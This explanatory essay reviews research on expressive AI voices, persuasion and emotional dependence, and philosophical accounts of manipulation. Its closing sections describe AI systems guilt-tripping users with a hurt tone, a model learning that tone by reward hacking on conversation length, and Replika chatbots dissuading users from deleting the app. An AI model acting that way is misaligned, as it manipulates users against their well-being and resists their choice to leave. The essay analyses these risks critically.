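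People tended to choose the meal that the neural voice had described. Dubiel and colleagues call the effect small to medium (Cramér's V = 0.27, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). The result was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the evidence is probably weaker than this suggests because the test appears to count each of the 73 people twice, once for the meals they chose in the neural voice and once for the meals they didn't, even though the second count follows from the first.

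Participants then rated seven possible influences on their choices, including ingredients, familiarity and health. The way the assistant had presented the meals came last, with an average of 2.95 out of 5. People who rated the voice as more influential weren't significantly more likely to have followed it. Dubiel and colleagues suggest that people explain a food choice with the reasons they have used before, and so never consider the voice. They don't claim that people were completely unaware of its influence, since those who heard two different voices gave presentation somewhat more weight than those who heard only Joey.

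The words were the same whichever voice read them, so the effect comes from the sound, but it may have little to do with warmth. Joey spoke at about 100 words a minute, against 150 and 180 for the neural voices, and its pitch was lower and flatter. Dubiel and colleagues acknowledge that the slow pace may have made the meals Joey read out harder to take in, though they doubt that anyone failed to understand it. The result would be much less worrying if the neural voices swayed people by being clearer and less tedious than if they did so by sounding affectionate.

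The study also depended on people hearing two competing voices, whereas most assistants use one. Dubiel and colleagues imagine a company exploiting the contrast by having an agent with a less attractive voice take over when someone wants to cancel a subscription. They think a company could get a similar effect with one voice by slightly degrading the sound when it reads an unprofitable option. Their experiment didn't test either tactic.

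### A warmer voice for medical advice

In their self-diagnosis study, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues kept the script fixed and found no effect of the voice. For each of eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, 81 participants chose one of three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a scripted AI recommendation that agreed with or contradicted their choice, and decided again, which gave 648 decisions to analyse.

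The researchers made two recordings of each recommendation, with the same German wording. One used an expressive female voice from the company ElevenLabs, with audible breaths and the filler "ähm". The other used a plain Microsoft voice that they had slowed down and lowered in pitch. They made the recordings equally loud. Every participant heard both voices, one in each half of the session.

People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement also raised their confidence by almost a full point, while contradiction barely lowered it. Neither these effects nor the time people took to decide differed measurably between the two voices. Participants did notice the difference between the recordings, since they rated the human-like voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy. They did not rate it as more competent, which may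 be what people care about most in a diagnosis.

The null result is stronger for confidence than for the diagnosis itself. The change in confidence after the AI agreed with people differed by about one point from the change after it contradicted them. This gap varied between the voices by only 0.05 points (95% interval −0.33 to 0.24), so a large effect of the voice on confidence is unlikely. For the diagnosis, the interval was too wide to rule out a substantial effect, mainly because almost nobody changed their mind after the AI agreed with them.

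The cases where the AI contradicted people are more informative. In those cases, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' coefficients imply that the odds of switching were about 16% higher with the human-like voice, a difference of a few percentage points. With 162 such cases for each voice, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect like the one in the Mandarin experiment, but not against a small one.

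Röthlingshöfer and colleagues offer two explanations. The content may have mattered so much that it left little for the voice to influence, or the voices may not have differed enough, since participants rated both as fairly artificial. Another possibility is that the human-like voice had opposing effects. Its warmth could have made the advice more welcome, while its "ähm", a familiar sign of doubt, made the advice sound less certain.

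The difference from the meal study might also be due to how much information people had. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar dishes has a few words of description and no strong preference. Someone in the diagnosis study had already formed an opinion, and then heard a reason to keep or change it. If this explains the difference, tone would have the most influence on the decisions people care least about, which would be somewhat reassuring. But the two experiments also used different languages, voices and measures, any of which could explain the difference.

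### Speech against text, and AI against people

Gausen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Voorveld and colleagues, which found that synthetic spoken replies to what a user had said were more persuasive than equivalent text. This is relevant to a company deciding whether to add a voice mode, but it reveals little about tone, because hearing a reply differs from reading one in many other ways. A listener can't skim, reread a weak argument or go at their own pace, and may feel more strongly that someone is there. All of this would also be true of a flat voice, so it might also have been more persuasive than text.

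Spoken and written praise can affect people in different ways. An older experiment by Bracken and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that praise from a talking agent made it seem nicer, while praise in text alone led to higher ratings of intelligence. Speech would have the advantage if people are more easily persuaded by someone likeable, but it might not if they are looking for expertise.

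OpenAI ran a much larger persuasion test before releasing Advanced Voice Mode in 2024. It measured shifts in the hypothetical party preferences of over 3,800 people in US states with uncompetitive Senate races. Participants either heard a recorded clip or had a spoken conversation, and the persuader was either GPT-4o or a human. The AI clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations.

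A week later, OpenAI measured the effect at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, so little of it remained. OpenAI classified GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion under preregistered thresholds. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns a single early model and may not hold for its successors.

It also can't show what a warm voice adds, because GPT-4o and the human speakers differed in their arguments as well as their delivery. GPT-4o would have 65% of the human effect if its arguments alone had 50% and its voice added 15 points. It would also have 65% if its arguments alone had 80% and an unconvincing voice took away 15 points. The first case would be a reason to worry about the voice, but in the second the voice would have made GPT-4o less persuasive.

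OpenAI's text results don't help to separate these possibilities, because OpenAI changed its method between the two tests. It rated GPT-4o's text as marginally medium risk, a step above the voice, but this doesn't show that speaking made the model less persuasive. For text, OpenAI measured opinions on selected political topics and compared AI articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI text was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of the 12 comparisons, which was enough to cross the medium-risk threshold.

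Some of the outside testers OpenAI hired to look for problems worried that false information might be more persuasive in audio, especially if someone instructed the model to speak emotively or emphatically. Testing this would have required people to hear the same false claims in an emotive voice and a flat one, and OpenAI reports no such comparison.

### Which designs isolate delivery

An experiment isolates the effect of delivery only if listeners hear the same words in every condition. Some studies of tone and choice come closer to this than others. The other comparisons test different things.

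| Comparison | Were the words the same? | What changed besides tone? |
|---|---|---|
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues: human-like or machine-like voice | Yes, apart from added breaths and fillers | The speaker's timbre and how artificial the voice sounded |
| Dubiel and colleagues: neural or older synthetic voice | Yes | The speaker and the clarity of the speech |
| Zhang and colleagues: five manners or a neutral voice | Nearly, after small adjustments | Possibly some of the wording |
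| Voorveld and colleagues: speech or text | Equivalent | Everything about listening rather than reading |
| OpenAI: GPT-4o or a human | No | The arguments and the identity of the persuader |

Swapping one voice for another changes pitch, pace, timbre and clarity together, even when the words are identical. Goupil and colleagues avoided this in their experiment on nonsense words by altering the recordings with software, but the recordings contained no claim to believe or product to buy. Applying the same method to a spoken recommendation would show whether falling pitch changes listeners' decisions as well as their impressions.

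With a speech-to-speech model, the wording tends to change along with the tone, as it did in the four-week trial of ChatGPT's voice modes. Researchers could avoid this by saving a single answer and having a text-to-speech system read it warmly to some people and flatly to others. But that would no longer test the product people use, in which a tender voice usually comes with tender words. A company that wants to know whether its assistant influences people too much should test voice and wording together, but it needs to test them separately to decide which to change.

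## Does an expressive voice make people emotionally dependent?

The experiments on shopping, meals and medical advice measured decisions people made within minutes. Emotional dependence takes longer to develop, so researchers have to follow people for weeks or months to detect it. The four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found little sign that an expressive voice made people more dependent than a formal voice or plain text did. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up more dependent on it, but the trial can't establish whether the extra use was the cause.

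### Four weeks with one of three chatbots

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a text chatbot, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also used three types of conversation, making nine groups in all. Some people could discuss whatever they liked, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life", or impersonal, such as how to explain inflation to a child. Everyone agreed to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and received $100 for finishing.

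The researchers tracked four outcomes with questionnaires. Loneliness was scored from 1 to 4. Socialising, scored from 0 to 5, was based on how many relatives and friends people had been in touch with and could confide in. Emotional dependence, scored from 1 to 5, was the average response to five statements, including "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot." Problematic use, also scored from 1 to 5, covered habits such as losing sleep, failing to cut down and hiding the amount of use from family.

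People spent longer with the chatbots that spoke. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Some of the gap between text and voice may be a measurement error, because the researchers had to estimate text users' time from their messages. Such an error is less likely to explain the gap between the two voices. Phang and colleagues found that, among the heaviest tenth of users in the trial, the most common combination was the engaging voice with no set topic.

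### An advantage for voice that didn't last

In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues compared people's scores at the end of the trial, adjusting for their starting score, age, gender and daily use. For the same amount of daily use, emotional dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice. Both voices were also associated with slightly less loneliness and less problematic use than text.

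These differences are tiny. The dependence score averages answers to five statements, so if about half the participants lowered one answer by one point, the mean score would drop by about 0.11 points.

The researchers then estimated how the effect of voice varied with daily use. The table shows what their estimates imply for someone with average use and for a heavy user, defined here as two standard deviations above average, or roughly 11 minutes a day.

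| Difference from text, in points | Neutral voice, average use | Neutral voice, heavy use | Engaging voice, average use | Engaging voice, heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Socialising | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

At heavy use, people with the neutral voice socialised less than text users and reported more problematic use. The engaging voice kept nearly all of its small advantage on dependence. Fang and colleagues wrote that the benefits of voice were lost with longer use, but their estimates support this mainly for the neutral voice. If expressive speech made people emotionally dependent, the opposite pattern would be more likely.

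However, Fang and colleagues no longer claim any of these differences. They revised the paper in October 2025 and wrote in the new abstract that "No significant effects were detected from experimental conditions". The main remaining result is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

A problem in the March analysis may explain the change. The regression tables list 981 observations, one for each participant, but their other statistics are only consistent with a model that used 4,905 rows, exactly five per person. Treating five rows from one person as five different people makes the results look much more certain than they are. With one row each, the margins of error would be about 2.2 times as wide (the square root of five). Neither the neutral voice's advantage on dependence nor its disadvantages at heavy use would then be statistically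 significant. The engaging voice's advantage on dependence would still be significant taken alone, with a p-value of about 0.01. But it was one of 16 comparisons between conditions in the same table, and the best of 16 results will often look that good by luck.

The March paper also included a more suitable model, which accounted for the repeated measurements from each person. In that model, the estimated effect on dependence was −0.05 for the engaging voice, with a standard error of 0.03, and −0.02 for the neutral voice. Neither was statistically significant. The plausible range for the engaging voice's true effect is about −0.11 to +0.01, so any harmful average effect at equal use is probably small. The data are much less informative about the few people who might react strongly.

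### Why equal use is a misleading comparison

All of these estimates adjust for the time people spent with the chatbot. The engaging voice might make people dependent by getting them to talk for longer, and adjusting for time removes that effect from the result.

The March coefficients give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Each additional standard deviation of daily use went with a dependence score 0.106 points higher. Fang and colleagues don't give the standard deviation in minutes, but the margins of error on their usage figures imply that it was about 2.7. The engaging voice's users talked for 1.81 minutes longer per day than text users, or 0.67 standard deviations. The calculation is then:

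- advantage at equal use: −0.114 points
- effect of the additional time: 0.67 × 0.106 = +0.071 points
- combined difference from text: −0.043 points

The same calculation changes the neutral voice's figure from −0.074 to about −0.03. More than half of each voice's apparent advantage therefore disappears, although neither does worse than text.

This is only an illustration, because nobody randomised how long people talked. It assumes that talking longer raises dependence by 0.106 points per standard deviation. If people who were already growing attached chose to talk more, the true effect of time would be smaller, and so would the correction.

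Adjusting for time could also make voice look safer than it is. Text users generally spent less time with the chatbot, so someone who typed to it for ten minutes a day was probably unusually keen on it, while someone who spoke to it for ten minutes was closer to the typical voice user. An analysis at equal use therefore compares keener text users with more ordinary voice users.

The direct way to avoid both problems is to compare the groups without adjusting for time, since the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. That comparison would capture all of a voice's effects, including keeping people talking.

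Fang and colleagues may also have missed an effect because of when they measured starting dependence. They recorded loneliness and socialising before the trial began, but first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, since people couldn't depend on a chatbot they hadn't used. If the engaging voice made people more dependent within a few days, their starting scores would already include the increase, and the analysis would remove it by adjusting for those scores.

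### Words, voices and people who dropped out

The comparison between the engaging and neutral voices is the closest the trial comes to testing expressiveness, but the two prompts changed the wording as well as the tone. In the researchers' analysis of the transcripts, automated classifiers labelled 43% of the engaging voice's messages as empathetic, against 29% of the neutral voice's. The engaging voice also implied that it could replace human relationships in 3.6% of messages, against 1.7%, and encouraged excessive use in 1.4%, against 0.5%. If the engaging voice had made people more dependent, those messages would have been as plausible a cause as the tone.

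People made more small talk with the engaging voice and more often asked the neutral voice for advice and explanations. An emotion-recognition system rated the engaging voice as happier. People told the engaging voice more about their lives and thoughts, but they expressed feelings about equally to both. Fang and colleagues took this as evidence that an emotionally engaging voice doesn't automatically lead users to express more emotion.

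The comparison with text is even harder to interpret. The text chatbot had ChatGPT's default personality, while both voices had custom ones, so no group heard ChatGPT's ordinary voice. The text chatbot was also the warmest of the three, with 47% of its messages classified as empathetic, and its users revealed the most about themselves. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, especially in public places, and that readers can imagine whatever voice they find most comfortable. Because text was hardly an unemotional baseline, a voice that did no worse than text could still have some effect of its own.

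One comparison in the trial changed the voice but not the instructions. People were randomly assigned one of two preset voices, Ember, which sounds male, or Sol, which sounds female. In an exploratory analysis, Fang and colleagues found that people who heard a voice of the opposite gender ended up 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more dependent. Both differences are larger than any between the voice conditions.

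This result is weak evidence because the analysis tested dozens of characteristics at once and the paper describes the variable inconsistently. The variable is opposite genders in general in the main text, but women hearing a male voice in the results table, and in the list of measures a higher value means the same gender. The result also concerns a voice's apparent gender rather than how expressively it speaks.

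Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can compare chatbots with one another but can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none. Participants became slightly less lonely over the trial and socialised slightly less with other people, but either change could have come from holidays or the season.

The study also lost many participants. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed it, and the researchers excluded people who skipped several days in a row, sent too few messages or used the wrong kind of chatbot. The nine groups ended up similar in size, with at least 99 people in each, which is mildly reassuring, but they could still differ in the kinds of people who stayed. If people who disliked the engaging voice tended to leave, its remaining users would mostly be those who got on well with it.

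### Why heavy use and dependence go together

The link between daily use and dependence is the trial's most consistent result, and Phang and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided participants into tenths by total use. The heaviest users became more dependent, reported more problematic use and socialised less by the end. Most participants did little more than the required five minutes a day, so the evidence on heavy use comes from a fairly small number of people.

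Heavy use could cause dependence, dependence could cause heavy use, or something else could cause both. Suppose a participant's relationship ended in the second week. She might talk to the chatbot more, see fewer friends and feel that she needed the chatbot, even if the extra conversations did her no harm. Adjusting for her score at the start wouldn't account for this, because the break-up came later.

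Phang and colleagues found some evidence that people's circumstances affected how much they used the chatbot, as participants who socialised less at the start went on to use it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Heavier use was more strongly linked to a fall in socialising (−0.22). Even that link accounts for only about 5% of the variation in how people's social lives changed, so total use would be a poor way to identify people in trouble.

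A trial could settle the direction of causation by randomising how long people talk, for instance five or thirty minutes a day. If it also randomised whether they heard a warm or a flat reading of the same replies, it would show whether tone makes long use riskier.

### More emotion in spoken conversations

Outside the trial, people who speak to ChatGPT do have more emotional conversations than people who type. Phang and colleagues found this using 25 automated classifiers, language models that each answer a specific question about a conversation. Five check for broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence on the assistant for emotional support. If one of these detects its theme, narrower classifiers check for particular signs, such as the user expressing affection or the assistant using a pet name like "sweetie".

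The researchers ran the classifiers on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024. Most classifiers detected their sign three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But the signs were slightly more common in ChatGPT's Standard Voice Mode, the older design that read written replies aloud, than in the expressive Advanced Voice Mode. This difference makes it harder to conclude from the comparison with text that voice makes people emotional.

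Standard Voice Mode couldn't detect a tremor in the user's voice, yet its conversations were already much more emotional than written ones. If expressive delivery were the main reason for this gap, conversations in Advanced Voice Mode should have been the most emotional, but they weren't. It is more likely that speaking aloud encourages people to confide, or that people who want to confide prefer to speak.

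The large gap in everyday use seems to come mostly from who chooses to talk rather than type. Phang and colleagues favour this second explanation because the gap disappeared when they assigned people to voice or text instead of letting them choose. Across the trial's 31,857 conversations, the voice groups did not clearly show more emotional signs than the text group. The text chatbot showed more of these signs in its own messages than either voice did. The engaging voice showed more than the neutral voice, but its users did not consistently show more themselves.

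Assigning voices and tasks may also suppress the behaviour the researchers wanted to observe. Someone told to discuss recycling with a voice she didn't choose is less likely to become attached to it than someone who picked her favourite voice and talks to it in bed at night. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed tasks and voices probably reduced emotional use. Although the trial is better evidence about cause, the platform data better reflects how people behave when left to themselves.

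The slight lead of Standard Voice Mode is weaker evidence than the gap between voice and text. Advanced Voice Mode was new at the time, and Phang and colleagues suggest users may not have been used to it yet. The researchers also didn't control who used which mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The classifiers analyzed only transcripts, so they could have missed it if the expressive mode, Advanced Voice Mode, was the more emotional of the two.

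The classifiers' other limits affect every mode. Phang and colleagues validated them on only a small set of conversations and applied them only to English. When the classifiers checked a conversation message by message, one positive result flagged the whole conversation, so longer conversations were more likely to be flagged by mistake. The results agreed reasonably well with users' survey answers about themselves. The classifiers are useful for comparing large groups, but much less useful for judging one person's conversation.

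### Heavy voice users over three months

Phang and colleagues also followed heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of messages on any day joined the group and stayed in it for the rest of the study. After removing those who mostly spoke languages other than English, the researchers had about 6,000 people, whose conversations they classified automatically over roughly three months.

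Even in this group, most people rarely or never had the kinds of emotional conversations the classifiers looked for. For each sign, the exceptions were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and for a few people the sign appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide these people almost completely. If ChatGPT's voice had made one user in a thousand badly dependent, a trial with 981 participants would probably have included one such person or none.

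To see whether heavy users were becoming more attached, Phang and colleagues calculated how the frequency of signs of attachment changed over time for each person who had used the voice mode on at least 14 days. If a warm voice gradually made people more attached, these signs should have become more frequent. They stayed level or declined for most people and increased for a small minority. The researchers couldn't tell whether the assistant's behaviour or events in people's lives explained the increases.

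The decline is less reassuring than it may seem. The study selected people for a day of exceptionally heavy use, so their use would tend to fall afterwards anyway. Three months is also short compared with most close relationships. The study had no similar group of heavy text users, so we can't attribute any trend to voice.

In a survey of 4,076 users, heavy voice users were slightly more likely than a random sample of voice users to call ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking to someone face to face. Only a minority of either group agreed with these statements. Heavy users were also somewhat more likely to say that a change to the assistant's voice or personality would upset them. This is a sign of attachment, but because the question combined voice and personality, we can't tell which one mattered to them. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while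 Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so it probably missed many voice users.

### Is it really dependence?

Some of what these studies count as dependence may be something milder, because some statements on the dependence scale mean less when they are about a chatbot than about a partner. It would be alarming if someone sincerely agreed that losing access would be unbearable. But a person who uses ChatGPT for work every day could agree with "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available" without any emotional bond.

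The results partly support this doubt. In the March analysis, people who had personal conversations were slightly less dependent at the end than those who could choose their topics. Among heavy users, the link between time and dependence was strongest for people who discussed impersonal topics, such as budgeting or planning a dinner party. Fang and colleagues suggest that these users might have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving. That could also be a problem, but it has little to do with a seductive voice. The revised paper's finding of no significant differences also applies here, so these patterns are only suggestive.

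Heavy use is also a poor measure of addiction. Fang and colleagues cite research on video games in which the most involved players were better off than lonely people who played more casually. A person can spend hours on something because it is good for them, or because it is the best of the few options they have.

But the sceptical case has limits. The trial's measure of problematic use includes losing interest in other activities and lying about the habit, which few people would call harmless enthusiasm. Research on the companion app Replika, also cited by Fang and colleagues, describes users who felt they had to look after the chatbot's needs and emotions, sometimes to the detriment of their own mental health. In the trial, participants who thought the chatbot shared their emotions ended up slightly more dependent, as did those who saw it as a friend.

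This is perhaps the most plausible way for a voice's delivery to contribute to dependence. If an assistant sounds hurt when someone says goodbye, its supposed feelings might be harder to dismiss than if the same words appeared on a screen. Neither study tested this. The trial measured people's beliefs about the chatbot only at the end, so they may have come to see it as a friend because they already depended on it.

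### Comfort for lonely people

An expressive voice may also do some good. Fang and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness over short periods, and one of students which found that chatbots might help prevent suicide. They also cite evidence that people who see more human qualities in a chatbot often feel less lonely and have better social lives. If so, the anthropomorphisation that worries OpenAI could be part of why chatbots help.

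The trial's own evidence is weak but also suggests a benefit. In the March analysis, people who were already somewhat dependent after the first week ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text. The estimates imply a final score about 0.3 points lower than a text user's for someone who started at 3 out of 5, but only 0.06 points lower for someone who started at 1. The repeated rows affect this result as well, and few people scored as high as 3. Still, if warm voices were most dangerous to people already at risk, we would expect the opposite result.

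Lonelier participants were also more likely to discuss their feelings with the chatbot, and a formal manner may serve them badly when they do. According to the classifiers, the neutral voice missed an opportunity to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, against 8.3% for the engaging voice, and lacked empathy in 10.7%, against 7.6%. Fang and colleagues think this coldness might be why heavy users of the neutral voice seemed to fare worse. They propose that a chatbot should respond to emotion without encouraging dependence, and perhaps become more distant as someone uses it more.

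A chatbot that grows more distant would be risky for someone who is using it more because something has gone wrong. A woman who starts talking to it for an hour every night after a bereavement would find it becoming colder just when she most wanted comfort. The change might push her to ring a friend, as Fang and colleagues hope, but only if she has one.

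## When does a warm voice become a manipulative one?

Manipulation and dependence can occur separately, so the trial results can't show whether a voice is manipulative. A voice can talk a stranger into a purchase during a single call without making them dependent, and people can come to depend on a voice simply because they enjoy its company. Whether a voice is manipulative depends partly on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. On the account that seems to fit voice best, a tone manipulates when it gives listeners a feeling, or a degree of confidence, that their situation doesn't justify, so warmth alone doesn't make a voice manipulative.

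### Three accounts of manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. They imagine a martini lover who shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they are tempting her, but she knows what they are doing and can take it into account. If other friends secretly plan to keep her sober by posting articles about calories where she will see them, they are manipulating her, even though she agrees with their aim.

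Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if it undermines the assumptions people rely on about why things around them are the way they are. A tone of voice can be hidden in this sense even though the listener hears it. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials want to discourage them from smoking. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the pictures to get people to drink instead, the influence would be hidden. The Mandarin shopping experiment comes close to this, because participants noticed the voices but thought they were just the normal style of shopping assistants.

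Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is completely open. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She knows what he is doing, but feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues reply that someone in her position either couldn't resist, which makes it coercion, or gave in to a bad reason, which isn't manipulation either. The dispute matters for voice because a hurt tone can work as a guilt trip without any words of reproach.

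The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes as treating manipulation as a form of trickery. For Noggle, manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation. He judged this by the influencer's own standards, so the father isn't manipulating his daughter if he honestly thinks she ought to feel that guilty. Others apply an objective standard, under which he may be manipulating her anyway. The objective version is easier to apply to an assistant, because a speech model probably has no view about how guilty a user ought to feel.

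A weakness of Noggle's account is that nagging and emotional blackmail can work on people who have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. Some philosophers therefore also count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation. Their example is a doctor who makes it clear she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and she could do that with her voice alone.

On a third account, manipulators exploit a weakness. Joel Rudinow wrote in 1978 that they either deceive people or play on a "supposed weakness", one the manipulator believes the person has. Susser and colleagues treat exploiting weaknesses as the usual means of hidden influence, and worry more when someone targets the weaknesses of a particular person. They discuss a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, about identifying when users as young as 14 felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertising.

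A speech-to-speech model could pick up similar information from a trembling voice. It would need the same information to respond kindly, so detecting distress can't be manipulative in itself. Susser and colleagues distinguish influences that exploit a vulnerability from those that help correct it.

### Whose intention is it?

All three accounts, as first stated, require someone to intend the influence. Intent is easy to establish if a company writes it down. The unofficial copy of Ani's prompt, if genuine, shows that xAI wanted her to be jealous. But a clingy tone could also emerge from preference training without anyone choosing it.

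The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, an algorithm that tests versions of an app and keeps whichever ones increase engagement. The algorithm could easily select features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, and another is to keep it and conclude that the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone. Some philosophers take a middle position and call the result "manipulation-like".

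Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. A careless influencer wants people to do something and disregards whether the method shows them any reason to do it. This definition suits voice training well, because a company can be careless about a tone it never chose. A company that released whichever voice kept people talking longest, and never asked why they stayed, would probably be manipulating them under this definition.

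Carelessness alone may be too broad a test for manipulation, though. A pleasant voice doesn't give anyone a reason to do anything, so hiring an actor who has one might count as manipulation. The encyclopedia raises a similar problem for any account that condemns all non-rational influence. People dress up for job interviews even though their clothes reveal little about what they are like day to day, but it would be odd to call that manipulation.

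A narrower standard would hold developers responsible if their assistant's voice produces misplaced feelings or beliefs and they haven't taken reasonable care to prevent this, without requiring proof of what anyone intended. There is a related problem of proof, because Susser and colleagues strictly count something as manipulation only if it works, and it would be very hard to show that a tone had changed a particular user's decision. They deal with this kind of problem by focusing on "manipulative practices", which a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

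### Four cases with fixed wording

The accounts are easiest to compare when the words stay the same and only the delivery changes. In each case below, we assume that the developer either chose the tone or should have foreseen it.

| Line and tone | Hidden influence? | Unjustified feeling or belief? | Exploited weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me what you can see", said calmly to a panicking user | No | No, unless the alarm is justified | No, it eases the panic |
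| "Okay, talk to you tomorrow", said in a hurt tone | Only if the user misses its purpose | Yes | Yes, sympathy or loneliness |
| "You can take those two together", said confidently when the answer is uncertain | Yes | Yes | Only if lack of knowledge counts |
| "What are you doing tonight?", said flirtatiously at the user's request | No, unless it has another purpose | Not if the user treats it as play | Depends on the user |

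A calm voice is the easiest case. Most people would guess that the assistant sounds calm in order to settle them, and if their fear is out of proportion, the tone brings it closer to what the situation warrants. But someone with chest pain may be right to be alarmed. If a soothing voice led them to lie down instead of calling an ambulance, it would have made them calmer than they should have been. Developers therefore need to consider what the user is panicking about before they approve a calm tone.

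The accounts differ most over a voice that sounds hurt when the user says goodbye. According to Susser and colleagues, a user who recognises the guilt trip isn't being manipulated, but one who notices the hurt without realising that it serves to prolong the conversation probably is. This account makes too much depend on what the user knows. If the app displayed a notice that the voice was designed to make people stay, the influence would no longer be hidden, but many users would still feel guilty about hanging up.

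Noggle's account better explains what is wrong. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, write that current systems' emotional displays aren't conscious or emotionally driven in the way human ones are. If that is right, the user feels guilty about hurting an assistant that isn't hurt. Anyone who thinks AI systems might have feelings will be less sure that the guilt is mistaken, but could still object to an assistant that sounded hurt whether or not it was.

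A confident tone on an uncertain answer is manipulative on at least two of the accounts. The nonsense-word experiment found that listeners treat falling pitch as a sign of certainty, and they can easily do so without thinking. LSE's *Should we trust the voice of AI* also warns that a natural voice can make a system seem more reliable than it is. This may also be the case where the manipulation is least likely to be intended. A model trained on actors reading finished scripts could sound sure of everything because the actors never had to wonder whether a line was true.

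Flirtation on request is usually the least worrying of the romantic cases. According to the encyclopedia, playing on people's emotions in a drama doesn't seem wrong, and someone who asks for a flirtatious character may want something similar. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship. Her view would explain the objections to the outfit remark in OpenAI's algebra demonstration.

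Even if a user had agreed to a flirtatious voice, it would be manipulative for the voice to become more tender just as the user's free minutes were running out. The tenderness would be a sales technique that the user hadn't agreed to, with its purpose hidden, and it would take advantage of any attachment the user had formed.

### Dishonest anthropomorphism

A voice can also mislead people about the machine without steering any particular decision. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* classifies types of "dishonest anthropomorphism", an idea from an earlier law article, *Averting Robot Eyes*. Zhang and colleagues describe this as using an agent's human-likeness to influence users, and cite work by Dula and colleagues that applies the idea to features of the voice.

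Critics can examine individual sounds by what each one suggests about the speaker. An audible breath suggests lungs, an "um" suggests someone searching for words, and a catch in the voice suggests that something hurts. Some of these sounds could be fairly honest. If an assistant said "um" only when its answer was uncertain, listeners would learn something true from it. But an audible breath would mislead whenever the assistant used it, because the assistant has no lungs.

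But the breath may also do the least harm, because few people would change their plans after hearing one. A hurt tone implies that the speaker is hurt, and a considerate person would act on that. A sound's falseness is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters, and a developer who removed every breath could still leave the assistant sounding hurt when it says goodbye.

Telling users that they are talking to a machine doesn't solve the problem. AIhub's *The AI pretenders* (2022) questions whether a disclosure in the fine print can make up for a lifelike overall effect. Kirk and colleagues recall ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum created in the 1960s. His secretary had watched him build it for months, but soon after she started typing to it, she asked him to leave the room.

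### Social reward hacking and socioaffective alignment

In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it can clean up more mess. Kirk and colleagues extend this to social behaviour. They define social reward hacking as an AI using social cues to shape what users want and perceive, so that it satisfies short-term rewards at the expense of users' long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be longer conversations, more personal disclosure or better ratings.

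The hurt goodbye shows how this could happen through tone. Suppose a developer trains a model partly on how long conversations last. The model says "Okay, talk to you tomorrow" in many slightly different tones, and when it sounds a little disappointed, a few more people stay for another minute. Training would favour the disappointed tone. The transcripts would look the same, so a developer who checked only the text would miss the change.

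Kirk and colleagues' definition includes emotional tactics that discourage users from ending a relationship, and they mention that Replika's chatbots have dissuaded users from deleting the app. They compare this with a failure of corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to change an AI system or shut it down without resistance. An assistant that made users feel guilty for leaving would be resisting in a small way, by using their feelings.

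Social reward hacking doesn't have to be intentional. Kirk and colleagues suspect it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least recognise an outside threat and guard against it. But it does have to harm long-term well-being, which is hard to demonstrate. Longer conversations alone, like those with the engaging voice in the four-week trial, don't show that it is happening.

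Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for the broader aim of aligning an AI system with people's goals while taking into account how the system and its users influence each other. A companion that someone talks to every day can change what they want and how they judge whether they are getting it. In machine learning terms, it affects both the reward function and the reward signal. Developers, however, usually try to align AI systems with what people want as if that were fixed beforehand.

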